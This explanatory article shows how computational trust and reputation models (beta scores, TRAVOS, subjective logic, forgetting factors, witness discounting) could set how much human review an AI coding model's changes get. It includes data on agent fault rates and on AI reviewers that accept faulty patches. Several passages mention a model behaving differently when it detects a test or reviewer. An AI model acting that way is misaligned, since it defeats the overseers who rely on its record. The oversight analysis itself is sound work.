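# Computational trust and reputation models applied to AI oversight

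## What a computational trust model does, and how it maps onto AI oversight

A computational trust model is a formula or short program that uses a record of an agent's past dealings to estimate how far someone can rely on that agent next time. Many models also use other parties' reports about the agent. Computer scientists have developed them since the 1990s for multi-agent systems, where programs with different owners trade and cooperate, and for online marketplaces, where strangers buy from one another. eBay's seller feedback score is a familiar example. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks for someone.

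Overseeing an AI model poses a similar problem. Suppose a software team uses a coding model that proposes 200 changes to the team's code each week. A careful review of one change takes half an hour, and the team has time for about 50, so it has to choose which ones to review. Of the last 40 changes it reviewed, 36 were acceptable and 4 contained a fault that mattered. The model's developer has published test results, another team in the company has its own experience with the model, and a second AI model comments on every change. A trust model gives the team a rule for combining this evidence into a number, which it can use in deciding what to review.

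### Trust, trustworthiness, reputation and reliance

Most computational models use "trust" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech, where it can mean a feeling, a judgement or an act. This sense goes back to the social scientist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust as the subjective probability one agent assigns to another taking a particular action, when the first agent cannot yet check and its own next step depends on the answer. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994) quotes his definition in full, and *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) adapts it for software agents that form temporary partnerships.

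It fits the code review closely. The probability is subjective, so two teams with different evidence can hold different values without either having made a mistake. It concerns a particular action, so the probability that the model writes a correct change to the payment system is separate from the probability that it tidies the documentation correctly. It applies before review, because a thorough review would leave little to trust. It also affects whether the team merges the change or looks at it first. The overseer is the person or AI that makes this decision, and the model's trust score is the estimated probability that it will do a given kind of task acceptably.

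The score is an estimate of trustworthiness. Teacy and colleagues use *B* for the trustee's real probability of meeting its obligations, and define trust as the expected value of *B* given the outcomes seen so far. Nobody observes *B* directly. In the sample, 36 of the coding model's 40 changes were acceptable, a rate of 0.90, but the model's true rate could easily be 0.84 or 0.94. TRAVOS therefore also reports confidence, the probability that *B* lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. Confidence is far higher after 900 successes in 1,000 than after 9 in 10, even though the proportion of successes is the same.

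Reputation is what the overseer can infer from other parties' reports. In the 2007 tutorial chapter *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang distinguishes it from trust by noting that a person can sensibly say either "I trust you because of your good reputation" or "I trust you despite your bad reputation." Someone who says the second has private evidence, usually first-hand, that outweighs the general opinion. Reputation is therefore one input to a trust score, and the coding team might reasonably set it aside once its own record is long enough.

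Reliance means acting on a model's output with less checking, or none. Jøsang uses an old rope to show how relying on something differs from estimating its reliability. In a fire drill, a person who thinks the rope might snap refuses to climb down it from a third-floor window. In a real fire, with no other way out, the same person uses it. The person's estimate of the rope's strength is the same both times, but refusing to climb is more dangerous in a real fire. Similarly, a trust score of 0.95 may be high enough to merge a new button label unread but much too low to do the same with a change to the login system. The team wants calibrated reliance, meaning reliance that rises and falls with the model's actual reliability, and a good score alone is not enough to achieve it.

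Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, reserve the term "trust model" for systems that specify the decision as well as the estimate. By that standard, 11 of the 18 models they classify qualify outright. They also show that an estimate alone can leave the decision open. If one agent has a trust value of 0.6 with a reliability of 1, and another has a value of 0.8 with a reliability of 0.4, choosing between them requires a further rule about risk.

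A more radical objection comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued in 1993 that trust adds nothing to economic analysis beyond reliability, utility and risk. Jøsang replies that the field's value lies in practical methods for collecting evidence, processing it securely and presenting the result to decision-makers. This seems the right answer for oversight, although it concedes most of Williamson's point, because a trust score is a reliability estimate. The trust literature adds long experience with evidence that is sparse, second-hand or dishonest.

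### From a 1994 thesis to registries of AI agents

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, Marsh set out to make trust precise enough to build into an artificial agent. The agent computes a numerical trust value for a partner in a given situation and cooperates if the value exceeds a threshold, which depends among other things on the risk and the partner's competence. The model was meant partly to save effort. Working out the possible gains and losses of every encounter takes time, and trust lets an agent treat some things as given, much as the coding team would like to do with 150 changes a week. Marsh also acknowledged a weakness that has never been fully resolved, which is that the same number may represent different levels of trust for different agents.

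eBay's system was much simpler. After a sale the buyer gave the seller 1, 0 or −1, and the site added up the ratings and displayed the total to everybody with a coloured star. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir credit such systems with being easy to understand and then list what they lack: a measure of reliability, any defence against false ratings, and any sense of time. A seller with 1,000 positive ratings who cheats the next 20 buyers still shows a total of 980.

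In the 2000s researchers began to model trust statistically. They treated each interaction as a draw from an unknown success rate, as in the Beta Reputation System of 2002, and developed ways to pool reports from many parties, as in TRAVOS, FIRE and EigenTrust. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) distinguishes individual-level trust, where a designer gives each agent the means to judge its partners, from system-level trust, where the designer writes the rules of interaction so that agents do not gain by cheating. The two complement each other. In the coding team's case, automatic tests that every change must pass and limits on what the model can touch belong to the system level, and they reduce how much the team has to rely on the trust score.

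AI agents have revived the field. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated, found that about 807 per 100,000 computer science works used the phrase "agentic AI" in the first five months of 2026. The previous wave of agent research, on services for a machine-readable web, peaked at about 143 per 100,000 in 2008. These figures track interest in agents generally, not in trust models, but the infrastructure for rating agents has grown too. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) dates the main steps: x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services over the web, in May 2025, and ERC-8004, a proposal for public blockchain registries of agents and of their clients' feedback, in August 2025.

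ERC-8004 went live in January 2026. By mid-May it held more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records across three blockchains, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most of the registrations were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file with at least one service address. The new papers draw on the old ones. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), on reputation penalties for marketplace agents, cites the Beta Reputation System, and *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), on reputation that varies by skill, cites EigenTrust.

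### How the models differ

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir sort the older models partly by distinctions from an earlier survey that Sabater-Mir co-wrote. Four of these matter for oversight.

Some models use only the truster's direct experience, and others add reports from witnesses, meaning third parties who have dealt with the trustee. The coding team's 40 reviews are direct experience, and the other team's verdict is a witness report. Direct experience is more relevant but takes longer to gather.

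A score can also be global or belong to one truster. eBay and public leaderboards of AI models show everyone the same scores. A team that keeps its own record gets a score specific to its codebase and standards, but it has to start with no data.

Trust also depends on context. The survey's example is that trusting somebody to drive a car differs from trusting them to play football well. A trust model with a single context would combine the coding model's results on documentation and security code into one figure. Suppose 30 of the 40 reviewed changes were documentation, all acceptable, and 10 were security code, of which 6 were acceptable. The overall rate of 0.90 would hide a rate of 0.60 on security code, where a fault does the most damage. Splitting the record by context fixes this but leaves only ten observations for judging the security code.

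Last, a model can be statistical, computing a rate from outcomes, or cognitive, representing the reasons for trust. The earliest cognitive model, which Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone published in 1998, separates the belief that the trustee is able to do the task from the belief that it will. A success rate counts a fault the AI could not avoid the same as one it could have avoided, but the two support different predictions about what happens when the stakes or incentives change. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir find cognitive models conceptually clear but computationally weak, since they often don't specify where the beliefs come from. An oversight team can therefore run a statistical model with the data it has, but the score won't show whether a failure came from inability or unwillingness.

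### The roles in AI oversight

The roles carry over from the marketplace without much strain.

| Role | In an online marketplace | For the coding team |
|---|---|---|
| Truster | The buyer | The overseer: a reviewer, or an AI that decides what to merge |
| Trustee | The seller | The coding model, or an agent that runs on it |
| Witness | Earlier buyers | Other teams, outside testers, the second AI model |
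| Outcome | The goods arrive as described, or do not | The change is acceptable, or has a fault that matters |
| Identity | The seller's account | The model's name and version, with its instructions and tools |

A trustee does not need a mind. Jøsang requires the truster to be able to assess evidence and make decisions, but allows the trustee to be anything, even a cryptographic key. Ramchurn and colleagues' definition also requires that the trustee have an opportunity to gain by defecting. Gambetta's definition can be applied to a coding model without settling whether the model has anything to gain.

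Overseers can use a trust score in three ways. The most direct is to set how much a human checks, which is the coding team's problem. The second is to decide how much weight to give one AI's word about another. If the second model approves a change, the team needs to know how much that approval should count, and so does any AI that merges changes because of it. The third is to choose among agents, which is what most of the older models were built to do. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that buy services from providers on blockchains. It derives ratings from 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, using the links between a provider and the parties a buyer already trusts.

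The team only needs scores that rank two coding models correctly to pick the better one. To decide how many changes to review, it needs each score to be close to the model's actual rate of acceptable changes, because a model that is acceptable 90% of the time produces 20 faulty changes in 200, while one at 97% produces 6. A method that ranks sellers well can still give scores that are too inaccurate for deciding how much to review.

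### Five assumptions to test

The older models work when outcomes can be observed, behaviour is stable, witnesses are independent, identities persist, and a bad score leaves the trustee worse off. Each of these conditions is doubtful for AI models, some more than others.

TRAVOS records 1 when the trustee fulfils a contract and 0 when it does not, which Teacy and colleagues concede is a simplification. This works when the outcome is clear, as when a buyer opens a parcel. But a fault in code can go unnoticed for months, and a change that nobody reviews may never yield an outcome. The reliability estimate also depends on which changes are reviewed. If the team picked its 40 changes because they looked risky, 0.90 probably understates the model's reliability across all 200.

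Stability requires a trustee's future behaviour to resemble its past behaviour, so TRAVOS compares only dealings under similar obligations. Stability also requires the trustee to treat everyone alike. Teacy and colleagues call this condition common behaviour and do not expect it to hold widely, since a trustee may put more effort into clients it values. An AI model could violate this condition by behaving differently when it detects a test. A developer could also break stability by updating the model without changing its name.

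If witnesses are truthful, judge success by the same standard and report independently, the truster can add up their counts and get the same score as if it had seen everything itself. Ten favourable reports that all rest on one benchmark are closer to one report than to ten independent ones. Deliberate deception is a worse problem than this overlap. On ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues flagged many reviewers as Sybils, which are identities that one party appears to control in bulk. The share flagged ranged from 59% to 91%, depending on the blockchain.

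Ramchurn and colleagues warned in 2004 that an agent could sell poor goods, leave, and return under a new name. FIRE and EigenTrust both assume persistent identifiers, as Petrova and colleagues point out, but today's agents often exist for only one task, and their identifiers disappear with them. The coding team is unlikely to face this kind of fraud from its own supplier, but it has to decide whether 40 reviews of one version are evidence about the next version, or about the same version with new instructions.

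The last assumption concerns deterrence. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent weighs the future business its reputation will bring against the one-off gain from cheating and starting again. When starting again is easy, reputation alone may not prevent cheating. A score that deters nobody can still be useful to the coding team, which mainly needs to predict faults. The team reviews more of the AI model's changes when the score is lower. Any commercial penalty falls on its developer, which may lose a customer.

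## Estimating reliability from a model's own record

A trust score is calculated from a list of outcomes, so somebody has to decide what counts as a success. A coding team could count a change as a success when it passes the automatic tests, when a reviewer accepts it, or when it goes a month without needing repair. The same work can get a different score under each definition, and no formula applied later can correct for a poor choice.

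### What counts as a success

Two studies from September 2026 show how much the definition matters. Both use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counts a merged change as reverted if, within 90 days, a commit with a revert-style message touched the file that the merged change had altered most. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looks for later changes, made within 30 days, that repaired a fault the merged change had introduced.

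| Agent | Revert within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex is the most reliable of the five agents when measured by reverts but the least reliable when measured by fixes. Devin's success rate is 0.855 on one definition and 0.963 on the other. Some of these differences may come from the samples, since the studies cover different sets of projects and the Claude Code fix rate is based on only 63 changes. But the Codex and Devin figures are each based on more than 1,500 changes.

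Both measures can miscount faults. A search for revert messages misses faults that were fixed by rewriting the code, and it could pick up the revert of a different change to the same file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had a similar problem with their first filter, which found a later fix to the same files after 22.9% of merged agent changes. They then had an AI judge, tested against human annotators, check whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had broken, and the figure fell to 4.5%. A team that blamed the earlier change for every later fix to the same file would overstate failures about fivefold.

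Faults also take time to appear. Only about half of the changes that needed a fix within 30 days got it in the first week, so counting a week-old change as a success inflates the score. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this by calculating the rate only from merges at least 30 days old, which cut their sample from 6,774 to 4,505. The coding team could do the same, but its score would then lag more than 800 changes behind the model's current work. Information available at merge time does little to help predict which changes will need a fix. Review time and the number of commits were similar overall for changes that later needed a fix and those that did not, although within a single project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing one.

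The team also has to choose a unit of measurement. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a code-analysis tool to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. The differences between the agents' issue counts largely disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. Larger changes have more room for faults. In Kraishan's sample, the median Claude Code change was 495 lines, compared with 52 to 96 for humans and the other agents, so a success rate per change compares quite different amounts of work.

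### Why acceptance is weak evidence of correctness

The easiest outcome to record is whether somebody accepted the change, but a merge without a review is weak evidence that the code works. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no recorded review. A human took part in reviewing about 16%. Human changes also go unreviewed: in projects that received both kinds, 35% of the human changes and 29% of the AI ones had no review.

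Human reviewers are also inconsistent. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. If those patches were all sound, a trustee that never made a mistake would score about 0.68 with these reviewers. The maintainers could also reject a patch for poor style, so a rejection does not prove that the code fails. Even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

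AI reviewers err mostly by accepting faulty work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a recheck of every label showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted 58.6% of the wrong patches and rejected 8.6% of the correct ones. Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

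Error rates like these flatten the score. If *B* is the true share of sound changes, such a reviewer accepts a share of

0.914 × *B* + 0.586 × (1 − *B*).

The acceptance rate is 0.88 at *B* = 0.90 and 0.82 at *B* = 0.70. A fall of 20 percentage points in reliability therefore lowers the acceptance rate by less than 7 points. A team that knows its reviewer's error rates can solve the formula for *B*, but this triples any sampling error in the acceptance rate.

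The stricter standard is open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, Shen and colleagues found that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. Other researchers had generated the stricter tests from the official fix, so a test can check for behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers' own tests can be too strict in a similar way, because developers write them to validate one particular change.

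Suppose the coding team counts a change as sound if a careful human review finds no significant fault and nobody has to repair it within 30 days. The team also starts a new record and picks changes at random, since its first 40 reviews may have favoured changes that looked risky. It reviews 60 changes over two weeks, and a month later 57 of them count as sound.

### From counts to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn counts like these into a score using textbook statistics. Let *B* be the model's true probability of producing a sound change. If every change succeeds or fails independently with that probability, the chance of a particular sequence containing *r* successes and *s* failures is

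*B*ʳ(1 − *B*)ˢ.

Before seeing any outcomes, the overseer treats all values of *B* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This assumption is called a flat prior. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each value after seeing the outcomes is proportional to its prior plausibility times the chance of those outcomes if that value were true. Because the prior is flat, the resulting curve has the same shape as the expression above. Scaling the curve so that the area under it equals 1 gives the beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, written Beta(*r* + 1, *s* + 1).

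The trust score is the mean of this curve. The area under *B*ʳ(1 − *B*)ˢ is *r*! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 1)!. To get the mean, multiply the expression by *B*, find the new area, which is (*r* + 1)! *s*! / (*r* + *s* + 2)!, and divide it by the old one. Nearly everything cancels:

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The coding model's score is 58/62, or about 0.935. This is lower than the observed rate of 0.95 because the flat prior acts like two extra outcomes, one success and one failure. A model with no record scores 0.5, and a single success raises it to 0.667. Jøsang and Ismail also rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns 0.935 into 0.87, so scores from two systems can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

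*Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller) makes the prior adjustable with two parameters. The base rate *a* is the success rate expected before any evidence, and the weight *C*, normally 2, is the number of outcomes the prior counts as. The score becomes (*r* + *Ca*) / (*r* + *s* + *C*). With a base rate of 0.9, the coding model would score 0.948 instead of 0.935. The difference is small after 60 outcomes but would be large for a model with hardly any record.

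Jøsang and Haller mainly wanted to handle outcomes with more than two grades. Suppose that of the team's three faulty changes, two had a moderate fault and one exposed customer data. With equal base rates for the three grades, the estimated probabilities are 0.930 for a sound change, 0.043 for a moderate fault and 0.027 for a serious one. Collapsing the grades into an average loses this detail. In Jøsang and Haller's example, a service with ten middling ratings gets the same average as one with five of the worst and five of the best.

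The original system can also record a partly satisfactory outcome as half a success and half a failure, and it can give valuable transactions more weight. But if one change to the payment system counts as five outcomes, the curve narrows as though the team had checked five changes. Keeping a separate record for payment work avoids this problem, although that record will be short.

Independence is a strong assumption for an AI model. If the model misreads a specification and makes ten faulty changes as a result, the formula counts ten failures, although the model made only one mistake. Counting ten successes when the model correctly repeats the same easy edit ten times is just as misleading.

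### How much evidence lies behind the score

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) compares one good outcome in two with 100 in 200. Both have a beta score of 0.5. The score does differ between 2 successes in 2 (0.75) and 200 in 200 (0.995). But a model that failed 49 of 198 tasks would also score 0.75, and its overseer would know far more about it than about a model with 2 successes in 2.

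The width of the curve provides the missing information, and there are two common ways to report it. One is the TRAVOS confidence measure, which *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) calculates as the area under the curve within the chosen margin (0.05 in the table). The other is a lower credible bound, the value that *B* exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

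| Record | Score | Confidence | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 100 of 200 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 57 of 60 | 0.935 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 200 of 200 | 0.995 | above 0.999 | 0.985 |

The bound is easy to work out by hand for a perfect record. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that *B* lies below *x* is *x* to the power *n* + 1. Two successes therefore give a bound of 0.37, the cube root of 0.05. This is a sensible estimate for an unknown model that has made two good changes, and it is too low to justify merging a third without review.

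In TRAVOS, an agent uses confidence to decide whether its own experience is enough, and asks others for their records if confidence falls below a set minimum. The lower bound is usually more useful than confidence for deciding how much to check, because confidence gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates, while an overestimate is more harmful to the coding team. The team can also use the bound to calculate how many faulty changes to expect. At a reliability of 0.935, it should expect 13 among the week's 200 changes, and at the lower bound of 0.88 it should expect 24.

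A fixed margin also becomes too coarse as reliability approaches 1. Reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.995 differ by less than 0.05, but a model at 0.95 produces ten times as many faults as one at 0.995.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Many papers on trust write the same counts in the notation of subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic that Jøsang developed. An opinion about a trustee divides one unit among belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. Jøsang and Ismail give the conversion:

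*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The coding model's 57 successes and 3 failures become a belief of 0.919, a disbelief of 0.048 and an uncertainty of 0.032. A model with no record has an uncertainty of 1. After two successes and no failures, its belief and uncertainty are both 0.5. The score equals the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of one half, the coding model's score is 0.919 + 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.935, as before.

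The notation therefore adds no information to the counts, but it makes ignorance explicit and comes with ready-made operations, including one for giving less weight to a report from an unreliable witness.

Its uncertainty figure, however, depends only on the number of outcomes, so a record of 57 successes in 60 and one of 30 in 60 both have an uncertainty of 0.032. The second record produces a much wider curve, and its TRAVOS confidence is 0.57, compared with 0.92 for the first. Wang and colleagues instead define certainty as half the total area between the curve and the flat prior, so it rises as evidence accumulates and falls as the evidence becomes more mixed. Two successes with no failures give a certainty of 0.38, and 200 give 0.97.

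### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures matter even if they hardly ever happen, such as a change that deletes customer records. Suppose the coding model has completed 300 tasks without such a failure. Its score is 301/302, or 0.997, but the 0.003 shortfall from 1 comes entirely from the prior, so the score is weak evidence of how rare the failure is.

The credible bound is more informative. Let *q* be a possible failure rate. Under a flat prior, after *n* clean tasks, the probability that the true rate is higher than *q* is (1 − *q*) to the power *n* + 1. Setting this equal to 0.05 with *n* = 300 gives *q* = 0.0099. So after 300 clean tasks, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% probability, and the record cannot support a much stronger claim. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, so the team needs about 30,000 clean tasks to get it down to 1 in 10,000.

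At 50 careful reviews a week, 300 tasks take six weeks and 30,000 take more than eleven years. Even if the team reviewed all 200 weekly changes, 30,000 tasks would take almost three years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then. One failure on the record raises the number of tasks needed for a 1% bound from 300 to about 470.

These figures assume that the checks catch every failure. The best reviewer setting in the study by Shen and colleagues caught 55% of the wrong patches. At that detection rate, 300 tasks with no detected failures give an upper bound of 1.8% on the true failure rate. The figures also assume that future tasks resemble past ones, but 30,000 routine edits are weak evidence of how the model handles an emergency database repair.

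A more favourable prior would shorten the wait, but only by assuming some of the reliability the team is trying to establish. A prior worth 1,000 clean tasks puts the bound at 0.3% before the team has checked anything. When a failure is both rare and serious, a track record of realistic length can't justify leaving the model unchecked. The team is better off making the failure impossible, for instance by denying the model permission to delete records.

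### Forgetting old outcomes

The beta formula weights all outcomes equally, which makes sense only if *B* stays constant. Jøsang and Ismail allow for change with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time an outcome arrives, the overseer multiplies both old totals by λ and then adds 1 to the successes or to the failures. An outcome from *k* steps back therefore has a weight of λ to the power *k*. At λ = 0.98, an outcome loses half its weight after about 34 more arrive.

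Forgetting helps when reliability drops. Suppose the coding model's true rate is 0.95 for 300 reviewed changes and then falls to 0.80. After another 50 reviews, a typical record without forgetting still gives a score of 0.93. With λ = 0.98, the score is 0.84, much closer to the true rate.

The price is a ceiling on the evidence. However long the record, the total weight of all outcomes cannot exceed

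1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ),

which is 50 at λ = 0.98. A model that never fails can therefore score at most 51/52, or about 0.981. At λ = 0.9, one of the values that Jøsang and Ismail plot, the total stops at 10 outcomes and the score at 0.917.

Forgetting affects the credible bound more than the score. At λ = 0.98, a record never carries more weight than about fifty outcomes, and fifty clean outcomes show only that the failure rate is below 5.7%. Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 clean outcomes, which requires a factor of at least 0.9967. A claim of 1 in 10,000 requires about 0.99997, and an overseer using that factor forgets almost nothing. A team therefore can't use one forgetting factor both to react quickly to a decline and to demonstrate very low failure rates. It could keep two records of the same outcomes, one with a low factor to detect declines and one with a high factor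 to provide long-run evidence.

The ceiling also depends on how often the overseer applies the factor. Jøsang and Haller apply it once per time period instead of once per outcome. With 50 reviews a week and a factor of 0.98, the record can hold up to 2,500 outcomes' worth of evidence if the factor is applied weekly, compared with 50 if it is applied after each outcome. Weekly ageing also moves the reliability estimate towards the base rate when no reviews take place, whereas under ageing by outcome the estimate doesn't change.

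In *Reputation assessment*, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues contrast gradual forgetting with the approach in TRAVOS, which ignores outcomes older than a threshold. They also point out that age can be a poor guide to relevance. If the coding model's next job is in the payment system, its payment work from six months ago may be better evidence than the documentation it wrote yesterday.

### When forgetting helps

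For years researchers chose forgetting factors largely by intuition. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, quote one rule of thumb, which sets the factor to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of outcomes over which behaviour stays constant. A trustee that changes about every 50 outcomes would therefore get a factor of 0.98. The rule's originators gave no method for estimating *m*.

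ElSalamouny and colleagues derived an exact formula for the long-run error of the beta score with a given forgetting factor. They measured error as the expected squared gap between the score and the true probability that the next outcome is a success. The formula applies to any trustee modeled as a hidden Markov model, which has several internal states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them at random with fixed probabilities. The overseer sees the outcomes but not the states.

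The result depends heavily on stability, the probability that the trustee stays in the same state from one interaction to the next. ElSalamouny and colleagues proved that for a perfectly stable trustee the error shrinks to zero as the factor approaches 1, so forgetting can only do harm. They also proved that the expected score approaches the trustee's long-run average success rate as the factor approaches 1. This helps explain why a factor near 1 also suits a trustee that changes state at most steps. Recent outcomes are then little help in predicting the next one, and the long-run average is the better guide.

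Between these extremes the formula is too complicated to interpret directly, so they plotted it for an example with four states, whose success rates were 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When stability was below 0.5, the error was lowest with almost no forgetting. When it was between 0.5 and 0.9, an intermediate forgetting factor worked best. Above 0.9, the error became very sensitive to the choice of factor. They concluded that forgetting makes sense only when the state changes fairly infrequently.

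AI models probably belong in the sensitive region. If a developer silently alters the coding model about once a month, the team reviews roughly 200 changes between alterations, which corresponds to a stability of about 0.995. Forgetting can help in this region, but a badly chosen forgetting factor can do more harm than good. If the developer announces the alteration, the team would do better to start a separate record for the new version.

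Wang and colleagues object to setting the factor by hand. Their method treats the old record like an adviser. It compares predictions based on the record with what then happened, and gives the record less weight when the predictions were poor. They tested it in simulations and on data from Amazon's marketplace. With this method, the team doesn't have to guess how often the model changes, but when there are only a few outcomes, a run of bad luck can look much like a real decline.

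ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer to model changes in behavior directly, using the hidden Markov model itself to make predictions. Suppose the coding model has a normal state, in which 95% of its code changes are sound, and a degraded state, in which 60% are. Before each new code change, it has a 1% chance of moving from normal to degraded and a 10% chance of recovering. The team starts 98% sure that the model is in its normal state. One faulty change raises the probability of the degraded state from 2% to 14%, and a second in a row raises it to 56%. The chance that the next change is sound is then 0.77. The plain beta score, after the same two faults on top of 57 successes in 60, would still be 0.91.

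This speed comes from the assumptions. Someone has to supply the number of states, the success rate in each and the probabilities of moving between them, and 60 reviews with three faults cannot determine these values. The 2009 paper used hidden Markov models to represent the real trustee and left their use as a working trust model to later research. The error formula also assumes that the trustee keeps returning to all of its states. A permanent update violates that assumption, as does a model that changes its behaviour whenever it detects a reviewer.

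## Adding the reports of other evaluators

Eight of the 60 changes in the coding team's new record were to the payment system, and seven of those were sound. This gives a score of 0.80 for payment work, but the TRAVOS confidence, with the same margin of 0.05, is only 0.30. The team reviews about four payment changes a week, so it would need roughly another 20 weeks to raise the confidence to 0.90. Other teams may already have the evidence, and a TRAVOS agent would ask them for it if its confidence was below its set minimum.

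### Pooling the counts

Suppose another team in the company reports that 45 of its 50 payment changes were sound, and a third team reports 28 out of 30. The simplest method is to add everything up, which gives 80 successes and 8 failures, a score of 81/90 = 0.90 and a confidence of 0.90.

Adding up the counts is valid only if the model performs equally well for every team (the common behaviour condition) and witnesses report accurately (which Teacy and colleagues call truth telling). The reports must also be independent, so a change that two teams reviewed should count only once.

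Breaking the common behaviour condition can cause large errors, because witnesses often have more data than the overseer. Suppose the coding model gets 95% of changes right at a firm with well-documented code, but only 80% for the coding team, whose code depends on many unwritten rules. The firm honestly reports 475 sound changes in 500, and the team has seen 40 in 50. The pooled score is 0.935, with a confidence above 0.999, because the formula treats all 550 outcomes as draws from a single rate. The team would expect 13 faulty changes in the next 200 and get about 40.

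### Discounting by the witness's own record

Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to reports from witnesses who have a good reputation themselves. If the witness's own record is *R* successes and *S* failures, and it reports *r* successes and *s* failures for the trustee, the report counts as

*r*′ = 2*Rr* / [(*S* + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*R*]

successes. The formula for failures is the same, with *s* in place of *r* in the numerator. Both come from subjective logic. The overseer multiplies the belief and disbelief in the report by its belief in the witness, and whatever is left over becomes uncertainty.

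Suppose the team that reported that 45 of 50 changes were sound has delivered 18 of its last 20 projects satisfactorily. Its report then counts as 6.6 successes and 0.7 failures. A report on more changes would add little, because the total can never exceed 2*R*/(*S* + 2), which is 9 when *R* = 18 and *S* = 2. If the team had a record of 1,000 successes and no failures, the same report would count as 47.5 outcomes, close to the full 50. A report from a witness with no record adds nothing.

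The weakness of Jøsang and Ismail's method is that someone who delivers projects well may not report honestly. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004) make this objection in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, which studies networks where devices pass on one another's messages. A device can forward every message correctly and still spread false ratings about its neighbours. Even an honest report can be wrong, since a model that writes good code may be a poor judge of other models' code.

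Buchegger and Le Boudec keep two ratings for each device, one for how well it forwards messages and one for how honestly it reports. When a device receives a report from another device, the witness, it compares the reported score with its own current estimate. The report fails this test if the gap reaches a set threshold. Each pass or failure updates the witness's honesty rating, which is another beta record with a forgetting factor. The device uses a report if it passes the test or if the witness already has a good honesty rating, but gives it only a small weight, such as a tenth. Devices share only what they have observed themselves, so that an observation isn't counted again when others repeat it.

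This test measures agreement with current opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose the coding team's score for the model is 0.93 when a newly formed team reports that only 2 of the model's last 10 changes were sound, because the latest version mishandles refunds. The report fails the test, and since the new team has no honesty rating yet, the coding team ignores a warning it needs. Buchegger and Le Boudec recognise that somebody has to be the first to report misbehaviour. Their system reduces the influence of dissenting witnesses without punishing them further, but the warning still goes unused.

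### How TRAVOS tests a witness

Teacy and colleagues compare a witness's past reports with what the overseer later saw for itself. The earlier report of 45 sound changes in 50 has a beta score of 46/52, or 0.885. The overseer divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. With five bins, the report falls into the one from 0.8 to 1.

Next, the overseer looks up the outcomes of its past dealings with agents that this witness had already scored in the same bin. Suppose 18 of 20 such outcomes were good. They produce the curve Beta(19, 3), which has 82% of its area between 0.8 and 1. TRAVOS uses this share, 0.82, as the probability that the witness's report is accurate.

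The overseer then shrinks the report towards the flat prior, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The report's own curve has a standard deviation of 0.044. With an accuracy of 0.82, the adjusted values are

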